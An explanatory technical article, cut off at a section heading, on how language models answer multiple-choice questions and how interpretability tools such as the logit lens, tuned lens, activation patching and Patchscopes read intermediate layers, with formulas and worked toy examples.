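# How language models promote answer options across layers in multiple-choice questions, as read by the logit lens

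## How a language model answers a multiple-choice question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions because a single letter is easy to mark. One prominent benchmark, MMLU, has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, with four options each. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers (around 30 in the small models that researchers most often analyse) and produce the answer letter only after the last one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, study what happens in the layers before that. Most of the evidence comes from models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights, which give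 the letter without writing out any reasoning first.

A toy question is enough to follow the computation from end to end. For *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a set of questions that contain their own answers. One prompt starts with an instruction to choose the best completion, followed by "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" It then lists four choices on separate lines (A is yellow, B grey, C blue, D pink) and ends with "The correct answer is:". The right response is A, and the model needs no knowledge of corn to give it. When the prompt left out the lettered choices and the models had to produce the colour word itself, every model in the study scored 100%, so a model that fails on the lettered version is failing at the multiple-choice format.

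The letters A to D are the option labels of this prompt. Every other entry in the model's vocabulary, including the word "yellow", is a non-option token. The answer position is the last token of the prompt, here the colon, because the model predicts the label from there.

### From tokens to scores

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. It looks up a vector for each token, a list of up to several thousand numbers in models of this size. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ in two steps:

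$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering the layer and $h_\ell$ is the stream leaving it. The formula omits a normalisation step that rescales the vectors before each computation.

The first step, attention, moves information between positions. Each layer contains a number of attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $t$ places on position $t'$ depends on how well the query at $t$ matches the key at $t'$, and the head adds a weighted sum of the values to the stream:

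$$a_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} a_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}$$

The softmax function turns any list of numbers $z$ into positive weights that sum to one, by $\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The constant $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. The sum covers only positions up to $t$ because these models process text from left to right. So the computation at "yellow" on line A of the corn prompt cannot use grey, blue or pink, which appear later, but the computation at the closing colon can use the whole prompt.

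The second step is a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which applies the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately. In its classic form, the transformation is $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied, MLPs hold about twice as many parameters as attention. An MLP at the colon has no access to other positions, so it can only use information that the attention heads have already moved there.

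This matters a good deal for the corn question. The stream at the answer position starts out as the vector for a colon, the same colon as in any other prompt, and everything that makes the answer A instead of B has to arrive through attention. In Olmo 7B or Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads each, 1,024 heads could in principle contribute. If the updates for all $L$ layers are written out, the final stream is a plain sum:

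$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\Big]$$

Researchers can use the sum to ask how much each part of the network added to the outcome. But each part's contribution depends on what earlier parts added.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the answer position $T$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

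$$s = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_{L,T}), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(s)$$

The entries of $s$ are the logits, one raw score per token, and $p$ holds the corresponding probabilities. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a layer that raises every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. For two labels A and B, $p_A / p_B = e^{s_A - s_B}$, so a lead of two logits makes A about 7.4 times as probable as B, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

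### Two jobs behind one letter

To get the corn question right, a model has to choose yellow as the answer and output the label next to it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named the second ability, linking the chosen answer text to its label, "multiple choice symbol binding" in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. Label binding is a plainer term for it.

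The researchers' example used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. When the options were listed as pizza, lollipop, French beans, GPT-3 gave the highest probability to A, meaning pizza. When the researchers reversed the order, it still gave the highest probability to A, which now meant French beans. This instability does not prove a binding failure, since a model that can't identify the right answer might also change its answer when the order changes.

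Better evidence comes from asking the same questions in two ways. The older method, cloze prompting, leaves the options out of the prompt and scores each answer text as a continuation of the question. It needs at least one pass through the model per option, and a common phrase can outscore a correct but unusual one. The other method lists the options in the prompt and has the model name a letter. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, GPT-3 reached 57.4% with the best variant of cloze scoring but only 41.4% by letter, so it apparently had knowledge that its letter choices did not reflect. Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on program code, showed the opposite pattern, with 65.6% by cloze scoring and 83.0% by letter.

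A wrong letter may therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the question, the format, or both, as Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) point out in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. Their experiments suggest that models handle the question and the format at different points in the prompt. The corn question itself poses little difficulty, but the model still has to handle the format.

### Which score counts as the answer

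Evaluators usually do not take the most probable token in the whole vocabulary as the model's answer. They compare the labels alone and pick the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{o \,\in\, \{A, B, C, D\}} p(o \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt. Suppose that at the colon a model gives a line break probability 0.40, "yellow" 0.25, A 0.20, B 0.06, C 0.03 and D 0.02 (invented numbers). A program that printed the most probable token would print a line break. The scoring rule records A. Some evaluators also rescale the label probabilities so that they sum to one, which turns A's 0.20 into about 0.65 and leaves the order of the labels as it was. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) uses this rescaled version, so the rule is still in current use.

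The scoring rule ignores the line break because it doesn't indicate any of the options. According to *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the remaining probability usually goes to whitespace, punctuation and the opening words of a passage of reasoning. How much goes there depends heavily on the prompt. When Wiegreffe and colleagues put three worked examples before the question, the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B gave nearly all its probability to the label it predicted. Without the examples, the label no longer dominated the probability across the vocabulary, but accuracy under the scoring rule was similar. So a model can rank the four labels correctly while giving much of its probability to other tokens.

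*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two kinds of error that this rule can cause. In one, the model's first token is not a label and the answer comes later in its text, so the rule scores a response the model would never have written. In the other, the top token matches a label but is not an answer, as when a capital A is the English article at the start of a sentence. Stanford's HELM benchmark suite switched from token probabilities to the letters that models generate, but Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives a more practical reason. HELM switched because many commercial interfaces do not return the probabilities. Researchers who have a model's weights can compute the probabilities themselves.

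Researchers who score answer options by their logits have to score the right token. Many vocabularies contain both "A" and "A" with a space in front of it, each with its own logit. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares prompts that end in a space after "Answer:" with prompts that include the space in the label's token instead. A mismatch between the token and the position can ruin a measurement. In one test of Microsoft's Phi-3 model, *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that the options' first tokens held a median of 0.93 of the probability at the end of the prompt, but 0.04 when scored one step later, after a prefix that the options shared.

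### Patching and probing

The model's final scores do not show where in the network the answer was formed. To find out, researchers mostly use two tools in addition to reading the logits directly.

Activation patching tests for causes. A researcher takes the corn prompt with yellow on line A and a second version with yellow on line B, and checks that the model gets both right. She runs the second version and saves the vector at the colon after, say, layer 20. Then she runs the first version and, at the same layer and position, substitutes the saved vector for the model's own. If the output swings from A to B, the vector carried enough information to determine the label. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of replacing a component $S$ is

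$$M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}_S$ the substituted vector and $M$ a measure of the output, such as the logit of A minus the logit of B. At the last layer the swap must succeed, because the logits depend on nothing else, so the informative result is the lowest layer at which it works. Even that result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. A test that patches one component at a time can also overlook components that back each other up, and Wong and colleagues add that patching only the final position may miss a choice the model made earlier in the prompt.

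A linear probe is a small classifier, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, that tests what information a vector contains. The function $g$ converts the raw output into a prediction. Researchers train the probe on vectors $h$ from many prompts while the language model stays fixed. They could, for example, train one on the vector at the end of line D to predict which of the four options is correct. High accuracy on new prompts shows that a linear rule can decode the property from that vector, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the right answer. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how accurate it becomes. Low accuracy is also only weak evidence that the property is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that a linear rule cannot extract.

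Neither tool directly shows how the four labels rank against the rest of the vocabulary at intermediate layers. The logit lens does this by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the vector at an earlier layer. Researchers can then measure at which layers the option labels gain on other tokens and at which layer one label overtakes the other three. These layers may differ. One layer could raise the scores of A, B, C and D above those of "yellow" and the line break while keeping the four labels equal. Another could create a gap between A and B while all four labels still rank far below other tokens, and the scoring rule would respond only to the gap.

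## How the logit lens and tuned lens read intermediate layers

To take a logit-lens reading of the corn prompt, a researcher runs the model once and saves the vector at the closing colon after every layer. She then puts each saved vector through the two operations that the model itself applies only after its last layer:

$$s_\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell,T}), \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(s_\ell)$$

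Here LN is the final normalisation, with its learned weights. A model with 32 layers gives 32 lists of scores, each covering the whole vocabulary, including A, B, C, D, "yellow" and the line break. The last list is the model's real output. The procedure needs no training and no data besides the prompt.

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The largest version has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The top tokens tended to be nonsense in the early layers, then words of roughly the right kind, then something close to the final output in the late layers. For example, after the words "an aut", an early reading was "oreceptor", and the final output was the correct "oregressive". By the middle layers, the eventual top token was usually already among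 the leading candidates.

### A model that stops early

Every layer adds its output to the stream, so the final vector equals the vector after layer $\ell$ plus everything the later layers add. If $u_k$ is the total that layer $k$ adds at the answer position, the model's real scores are

$$s = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LN}\Big(h_{\ell,T} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' updates to zero, as *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) describes it. A reading at layer 20 of 32 is therefore exactly what the model would output without its last 12 layers.

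Models aren't trained to have their intermediate layers decoded this way, so the results may not make sense. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave two reasons why they often do. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, which makes it easy for neighbouring layers to keep the same coordinates. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a network could compute exactly what GPT-2 does while each layer first rotates the vectors onto new axes. The vectors would still contain all the information, but the lens would return gibberish. How well the lens works therefore has to be tested for each model and layer.

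Later layers can also overturn an early reading. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which philosophy students applied the lens to Llama 3.1 8B. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly at several intermediate layers, but the top prediction at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Curth and colleagues found a larger reversal when they asked Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning about chains of ten family relationships. The correct answer was the top token in up to 50% of cases at some intermediate layers, but in only 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. They suspect that part of the drop came from prompting the model without its chat format.

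### Why normalisation comes first

During training, the unembedding only ever receives normalised vectors, so the lens has to normalise as well. Llama, Qwen and many other current models use RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared entry and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \frac{g_i\, h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}$$

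The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

A lens without normalisation turns changes in the length of a vector into changes in confidence. Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and only two tokens, A and B. The state after some layer is (3, 4), both normalisation gains are 1, and the unembedding takes the first entry as A's logit and the second as B's. The mean squared entry is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5 and its root is 3.54, so the normalised vector is about (0.85, 1.13). B leads by 0.28 and gets 57% of the probability. Without normalisation, B would lead by 1 and get 73%. At a layer with the state (30, 40), which points in the same direction, B would still get 57% with normalisation, but without it B would lead by 10 and get more than 99.99%.

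With gains of 1, skipping the step distorts the probabilities but keeps the order. Real gains differ between entries, so skipping it can also change the order. If the first gain were 2, the correct reading would be (1.70, 1.13), with A ahead, but the raw vector would still put B ahead. GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean entry before rescaling.

Published versions of the logit lens normalise the hidden state differently, so their probabilities are not directly comparable. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the formula as $W_U h_\ell$, without normalisation. The plots in *interpreting GPT* use layer norm without its learned rescaling. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a toolkit for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, applies the model's full final normalisation.

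### What a single head or MLP adds

The same projection works on the pieces of the sum. A researcher can project the vector that one attention head or MLP adds at the colon, to see how far it pushes A above B. Wang's toolkit records the attention and MLP outputs of every layer separately for this kind of analysis. For a component with output $u_c$, the direct contribution to the logit difference is

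$$\Delta_c = (w_A - w_B) \cdot \frac{g \odot u_c}{\sigma}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the rows of the unembedding for the two labels, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the complete final stream. As long as $\sigma$ keeps its actual value, the contributions of all components and of the starting vector add up exactly to the final logit difference.

But $\sigma$ depends on every component, so changing or removing one rescales the contributions of the others. Suppose the toy model's final stream is (3, 4), where attention wrote (3, 0) and the MLP wrote (0, 4). With the shared divisor of 3.54, attention contributes 0.85 to A and the MLP contributes 1.13 to B, which matches the full reading. Removing attention's output changes the stream to (0, 4), which lowers the divisor to 2.83 and raises B's logit to 1.41. B's lead over A grows by 1.13, although attention's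 direct contribution to A was only 0.85. Normalising each piece by its own length is worse still, because (3, 0) becomes (1.41, 0) and (0, 4) becomes (0, 1.41), so the two labels appear tied.

In a real model, one head among a thousand usually changes $\sigma$ very little. A more serious gap is that a direct contribution leaves out a component's effects through later layers. A head in layer 15 could contribute nothing directly and still determine the answer if an MLP in layer 20 depends on the head's output.

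### The tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) documented several models on which the logit lens worked badly. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. On the corn prompt, the top token at the colon would then be a colon. In an example from GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens's output was uninterpretable before layer 21, even with a variant that passes the saved vector through the model's last layer before decoding it.

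They also measured whether the lens favours some tokens systematically. For this they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to outcomes that $p$ considers likely:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability over a large body of text as the model's final output does. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens's average distribution diverged from the final output's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, diverged by 0.0068 bits.

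Belrose and colleagues traced the trouble to two assumptions. The logit lens treats the later layers' output as zero, but those layers may add much the same vector whatever the prompt, and the model may rely on that constant. A learned offset $b_\ell$ can put it back. The logit lens also assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. In practice the pattern of variation among the entries drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the final layer. A few entries also take on extreme values at some layers and not at others, such as two that first appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B. A learned matrix $A_\ell$ can translate between the coordinates. The tuned lens applies both corrections before the ordinary readout:

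$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

A matrix followed by an offset is an affine map. For each layer, training looks for the map that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L(x) \,\|\, q_\ell(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_L(x)$ is the model's final distribution for text $x$ and $q_\ell(x)$ is the tuned lens's distribution at layer $\ell$. The model and its unembedding stay fixed. The target is the model's own output, whether right or wrong, so the map gains nothing by learning facts that the model lacks. Every map starts as the identity, which makes the tuned lens equal to the logit lens before training. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and their code could fit a full set of maps in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

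In the toy model, suppose that this layer stores its axes in swapped order, with the evidence for A on the second axis and the evidence for B on the first, and that a later layer swaps them back. The logit lens still reads (3, 4) as a lead for B. The right translation is

$$A_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

It turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), which normalises to about (1.13, 0.85), so A leads by 0.28. The vector alone doesn't show which reading is correct, because that depends on what the later layers do with it. The tuned lens learns what they do from its training on the final output.

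The trained maps greatly reduced the bias in GPT-Neo 2.7B, and they predicted text better than the logit lens in all the model families tested. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On one test set, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on the other the two lenses did not differ significantly. Researchers studying an instruction-tuned model may therefore be able to reuse a lens from its base model.

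A trained readout could still depend on features that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the state that influenced the tuned lens most. They then erased each direction from the running model, by fixing it at its average value, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model's output (rank correlation 0.89). This does not show that the model has already turned those directions into a preference for a token at that layer.

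### Information that the unembedding misses

Both lenses show only the information that affects token scores. In the logit lens, the difference between the scores of A and B depends on a single direction, $w_A - w_B$, in a space of several thousand dimensions, and three directions are enough to rank all four labels. The state at the colon could encode "yellow", or the line on which yellow appears, along any of the remaining directions without affecting the order of the labels.

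The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why early layers tend to decode into gibberish, suggesting that they may hold low-level information, such as a token's position, at right angles to the unembedding. This is too strong if taken literally, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the vector has entries, so hardly any direction is at right angles to all of them. Information can much more easily have no effect on the logits of four particular labels.

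Because of normalisation, information that contributes to neither label's score can still change the gap between them. If the toy state gains a third axis with the value 10, normalising (3, 4, 10) gives about 0.46 on A's axis and 0.62 on B's, so B's lead shrinks from 0.28 to 0.15. A small gap at a middle layer may mean that the evidence is weak, or only that the vector has large values on other axes.

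Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information is lost in the readout of three models that accept images. They showed each model a scene and asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". Linear probes on the best layer of the residual stream recovered almost every property of the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects the question never mentioned. Only the queried object's location was harder to decode. The final logits of "Yes" and "No" held mainly information that could change the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. Tuned-lens readings of the same two tokens across all layers kept much more information about the scene than the two final logits did. A similar compression occurs when a text model answers a multiple-choice question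 with one letter.

An example from *interpreting GPT* shows why it is hard to interpret a word that ranks high only in late layers. GPT-2 received a text that opened with "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter". A second sentence of the same form broke off just before "plasma" was due again, and the model correctly continued with that word. Under the logit lens, "plasma" ranked low at that position until the last few layers. Attention heads may have retrieved the word only in the late layers, or they may have retrieved it earlier in a form that the unembedding could not decode. The logit lens cannot distinguish these cases, though activation patching at the same position could help.

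Some newer readouts measure something other than the next token. For each word in a Claude model's vocabulary, for example, Anthropic's Jacobian lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point. Such a readout could detect a concept that influences later text without ranking high as the next token.

### What a trained map can add

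The tuned lens recovers some of the information that the logit lens misses, but the map can also introduce tokens of its own. Suppose that an early state were the same for every text. The lens would then have to return a single distribution each time, and the one that minimises the training objective is the average of the model's final outputs:

$$q^*(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_L(v \mid x)\big]$$

In ordinary English text, that average gives a large share of the probability to tokens like "the" and the comma. Real states always carry some information about the next token, but the less they carry, the closer the best reading comes to this average. The offset $b_\ell$ can produce these common tokens without using any information from the state.

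Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found common tokens at the top of their early tuned-lens readings and tested whether the lens had caused this. They found that frequent tokens had comparable probabilities at each layer and in the final output. They also trained their own lenses, giving the most frequent token only a thousandth of its usual training updates, and it still dominated the early readings. They conclude that the pattern reflects the information in the early states, not a bias of the lens.

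The second test makes it unlikely that heavy exposure to one token during training explains the pattern. The comparison of probabilities is weaker evidence, since a lens that defaulted to $q^*$ would match the final output's average exactly. Both results are also consistent with an early state that carries little information about the next token. A tuned-lens reading of "the" at layer 2 is therefore poor evidence that the model itself has promoted "the" at that layer.

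A map may also predict the result of work that later layers have yet to do. If the axes in the toy example had never been swapped, B really would lead at (3, 4). Later layers might still always add (3, 0) to states of this kind, because they work out something that favours A. A map with $A_\ell$ equal to the identity and $b_\ell = (3, 0)$ would then turn the state into (6, 4), and the lens would show A in the lead before the model had done the work that puts it there. This map would do as well on the training objective as the swap did in the earlier example, because both match the final output.

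Barez and colleagues make this objection to the tuned lens in general terms. They say the lens is designed to show what the model will probably predict, and that its maps can hide intermediate steps by making early readings resemble the final output. They cite 2026 experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which the tuned lens skipped over intermediate computation more than the logit lens did. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that facts appear earlier under the tuned lens and treats this as a sign that they emerge earlier in the network. That inference is safe only if the maps translate information already present at a layer, without adding predictions of what later layers will compute.

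Suppose a state separately encoded "the answer is yellow" and "yellow is on line A", each readable by a linear rule. Producing the label A would require matching the two, and an affine map cannot do this for every combination of answers and lines. It can still use simpler regularities, such as a model's preference for a particular letter.

### Checks against other readouts

Patchscopes uses the model's own later layers to read a vector, instead of a fixed or trained map. Like activation patching, it copies a vector from one run into another, but the second run uses an inspection prompt designed to reveal what the vector contains. A prompt might repeat a series of words ("dog dog, tree tree, x"), with the saved vector in place of the x, so that the model tends to complete the pattern with a word for what the vector represents. Because the copied vector passes through further attention and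 MLP layers, the method can pick up information that a single matrix multiplication would miss. However, these layers can also add information that the original run had not yet computed.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Patchscopes with the logit lens on three models and seven benchmarks. Unlike most models in multiple-choice studies, these wrote out their reasoning. At each of 8,864 written steps, the researchers used both methods to judge whether the model's internal state already pointed to the correct answer.

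| Comparison with the logit lens | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only the logit lens detects the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |

In the remaining 24.4% of steps at the middle layers, only Patchscopes detected the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, in that it misses answers but rarely reports one that Patchscopes does not confirm. The numbers support this, with two reservations. First, a lens that never detected an answer at the middle layers would also score 0.0% in the bottom row. Second, the logit lens reproduces the model's own output at the last layer, and it matched that output more than 99% of the time in the same set of checks, yet the two methods still differed on about a quarter of the steps at the final layers. At least there, faulty decoding of the next token can't explain the difference. Either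 Patchscopes was detecting something other than the model's next token, or its extra computation was supplying the answer.

Li and colleagues also trained tuned lenses. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the tuned lenses' yes-or-no judgements agreed with the logit lens's in 99.2% to 100% of cases. But they trained these lenses on only 30 examples, and if a tuned lens starts as the identity map and barely changes during training, it will almost automatically agree with the logit lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can stand in for closed ones, made a similar comparison on 100 yes/no reading questions. The choice of lens did not appear to affect the results much, but the check used a single training run and only a few layers.

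Belrose and colleagues found larger differences between the lenses when they used them to measure depth. For each question in a set of standard tasks, they recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top prediction stopped changing. They compared this with how late in training the model had settled on its answer to the same question, assuming that hard questions take more layers and more training. The correlation between the two measures was stronger under the tuned lens on 8 of 11 tasks and under the logit lens on the other three. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The choice of lens can therefore change the layer at which a prediction appears to settle, even when both lenses show that the answer is present.

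### Which lens suits which question

Gupta and colleagues chose the tuned lens because intermediate layers may not use the same coordinates as the unembedding. This is a good reason to use it in models like BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens gives little useful information, and in the early layers of many others. The tuned lens is also the natural choice for measuring how well a layer's state predicts the final answer.

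Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to measure how close each layer's state is to one from which the unembedding can produce the answer directly. A tuned lens would have shown what the state was likely to become after more processing. Their prompts told a short story about a family and stopped mid-sentence, where the next word had to be a relation such as "daughter". In every model family they tried, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and with up to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens gave words for relatives a very high total probability from about two-thirds of the way up the layers. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in Qwen 2.5. The logit lens, which needs no training, is therefore usable in the later layers of current models, at least when the prompt allows only a small set of one-token answers, as a multiple-choice prompt does.

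Another advantage of the logit lens for comparing A, B, C and D is that its readings depend only on the model's own weights, whereas a tuned lens's readings also depend on the text used to train it. Developers usually train tuned lenses on general text, which rarely calls for one of four option letters, so a lens that is accurate on average may be less accurate where a prompt does. None of the comparisons above tested how well either lens ranks the four letters at such a position. If both lenses show A overtaking B at about the same layer, the tuned lens's training is unlikely to have caused the change. If only the tuned lens shows it early, the layer may store the letters in different coordinates from the final layer, or the tuned lens may be predicting what later layers will compute. Patching the layer's state into another prompt is one way to investigate which.

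## Measuring the competition between options and other tokens

Researchers reduce the long list of scores that a lens gives at each layer to a few numbers that they can follow through the network. Let $O$ be the set of option labels and $V$ the whole vocabulary, and let $s_\ell(v)$ and $p_\ell(v)$ be the logit and probability of token $v$ at layer $\ell$. Two of the measures are ranks:

$$r_\ell(o) = 1 + \big|\{o' \in O : s_\ell(o') > s_\ell(o)\}\big|, \qquad R_\ell(v) = 1 + \big|\{v' \in V : s_\ell(v') > s_\ell(v)\}\big|$$

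The option rank $r_\ell$ is a label's place among the labels alone, from 1 to 4 on the corn prompt, while the vocabulary rank $R_\ell$ is a token's place among all tokens. *LLM Microscope* tracks the vocabulary rank of the token that the model eventually outputs, because rank shows more directly than probability what a model would write.

Ranks ignore distances, so researchers also measure the option mass $M_\ell$ and the logit difference $G_\ell$:

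$$M_\ell = \sum_{o \in O} p_\ell(o), \qquad G_\ell = s_\ell(o_1) - s_\ell(o_2)$$

The option mass is the total probability of the labels. In the logit difference, $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the labels with option ranks 1 and 2 at that layer. The fifth measure, layer-wise accuracy, needs a set of $N$ questions. It is the share of them on which the correct label $o^*_q$ has option rank 1:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r_\ell(o^*_q) = 1\big]$$

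A raw logit on its own is not a useful measure, because an equal rise $c$ in every logit cancels out of the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{s(v)+c}}{\sum_w e^{s(w)+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s(v)}}{e^c \sum_w e^{s(w)}} = p(v)$$

A graph in which A's logit climbs steadily through the layers therefore doesn't show that A is gaining on anything. What matters for the option mass is how the labels move relative to the other tokens:

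$$\frac{M_\ell}{1 - M_\ell} = \frac{\sum_{o \in O} e^{s_\ell(o)}}{\sum_{v \notin O} e^{s_\ell(v)}}$$

If a layer raises only the logits of the four labels, each by $c$, this ratio grows by a factor of $e^c$, but the option ranks and the logit difference do not change.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only five tokens, A, B, C, D and "The", and B is the correct answer to a question. The logits below are invented.

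| | Layer 10 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Logit of B | 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Logit of C | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Logit of D | 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Logit of "The" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Option rank of B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vocabulary rank of B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option mass | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| Probability of B | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
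| Logit difference | 0.5 (A leads) | 0.2 (B leads) | 0.4 (B leads) | 4.0 (B leads) |

At layer 18, B becomes the highest-ranked option, but "The" is still the top token overall. Between layers 18 and 24, each option label gains 3.0 to 3.2 logits. This puts all four labels above "The" but increases B's lead over A by only 0.2 logits. B is 1.5 times as probable as A at layer 24 and about 55 times as probable by layer 30. A rule that names a single layer as the point of decision could therefore pick 18, 24 or 30, depending on which measure it uses.

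The option rank of B is the same at the last three layers, so it doesn't reflect the rise of the labels over "The" or the growth of B's lead. The vocabulary rank reflects only the first of these changes. The option mass shows that the labels hold most of the probability by layer 24, but not which label leads, since four equally likely labels could also add up to 0.91. The logit difference doesn't include "The". It is also never negative, because the leader is chosen again at each layer, so a graph of it would show a dip from 0.5 to 0.2 but not the switch from A to B. Researchers can see the switch by following a fixed pair instead, as the logit of B minus the logit of A goes from −0.5 to 0.2, 0.4 and 4.0.

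The size of a real vocabulary makes the option mass harder to interpret. If the model had 50,000 more tokens, each with a logit of 0, the option mass at layer 24 would be about 0.01 instead of 0.91, even though the labels would still be the four most probable tokens. A low option mass can therefore mean either that one word is more probable than the labels or that many improbable tokens together hold most of the probability.

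Layer-wise accuracy also has problems. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, computed it from the label logits of four models, with 100 questions from each of four datasets. A layer scores about 25% if it ranks the labels at random, or if it puts A first on every question and A is correct a quarter of the time. With 100 questions, the standard error around 25% is 4.3 points, so a layer that scores 31% may still be ranking the labels at random. When the model's final answer is wrong, a layer that already ranks that answer first also counts as wrong.

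For this last reason, they also average the option rank of the label the model finally picks, right or wrong. Random order would give an average of 2.5. The average loses information too, since 1.5 could mean the label is first on half the questions and second on the rest, or first on five-sixths and last on one-sixth.

### Which token stands for an option

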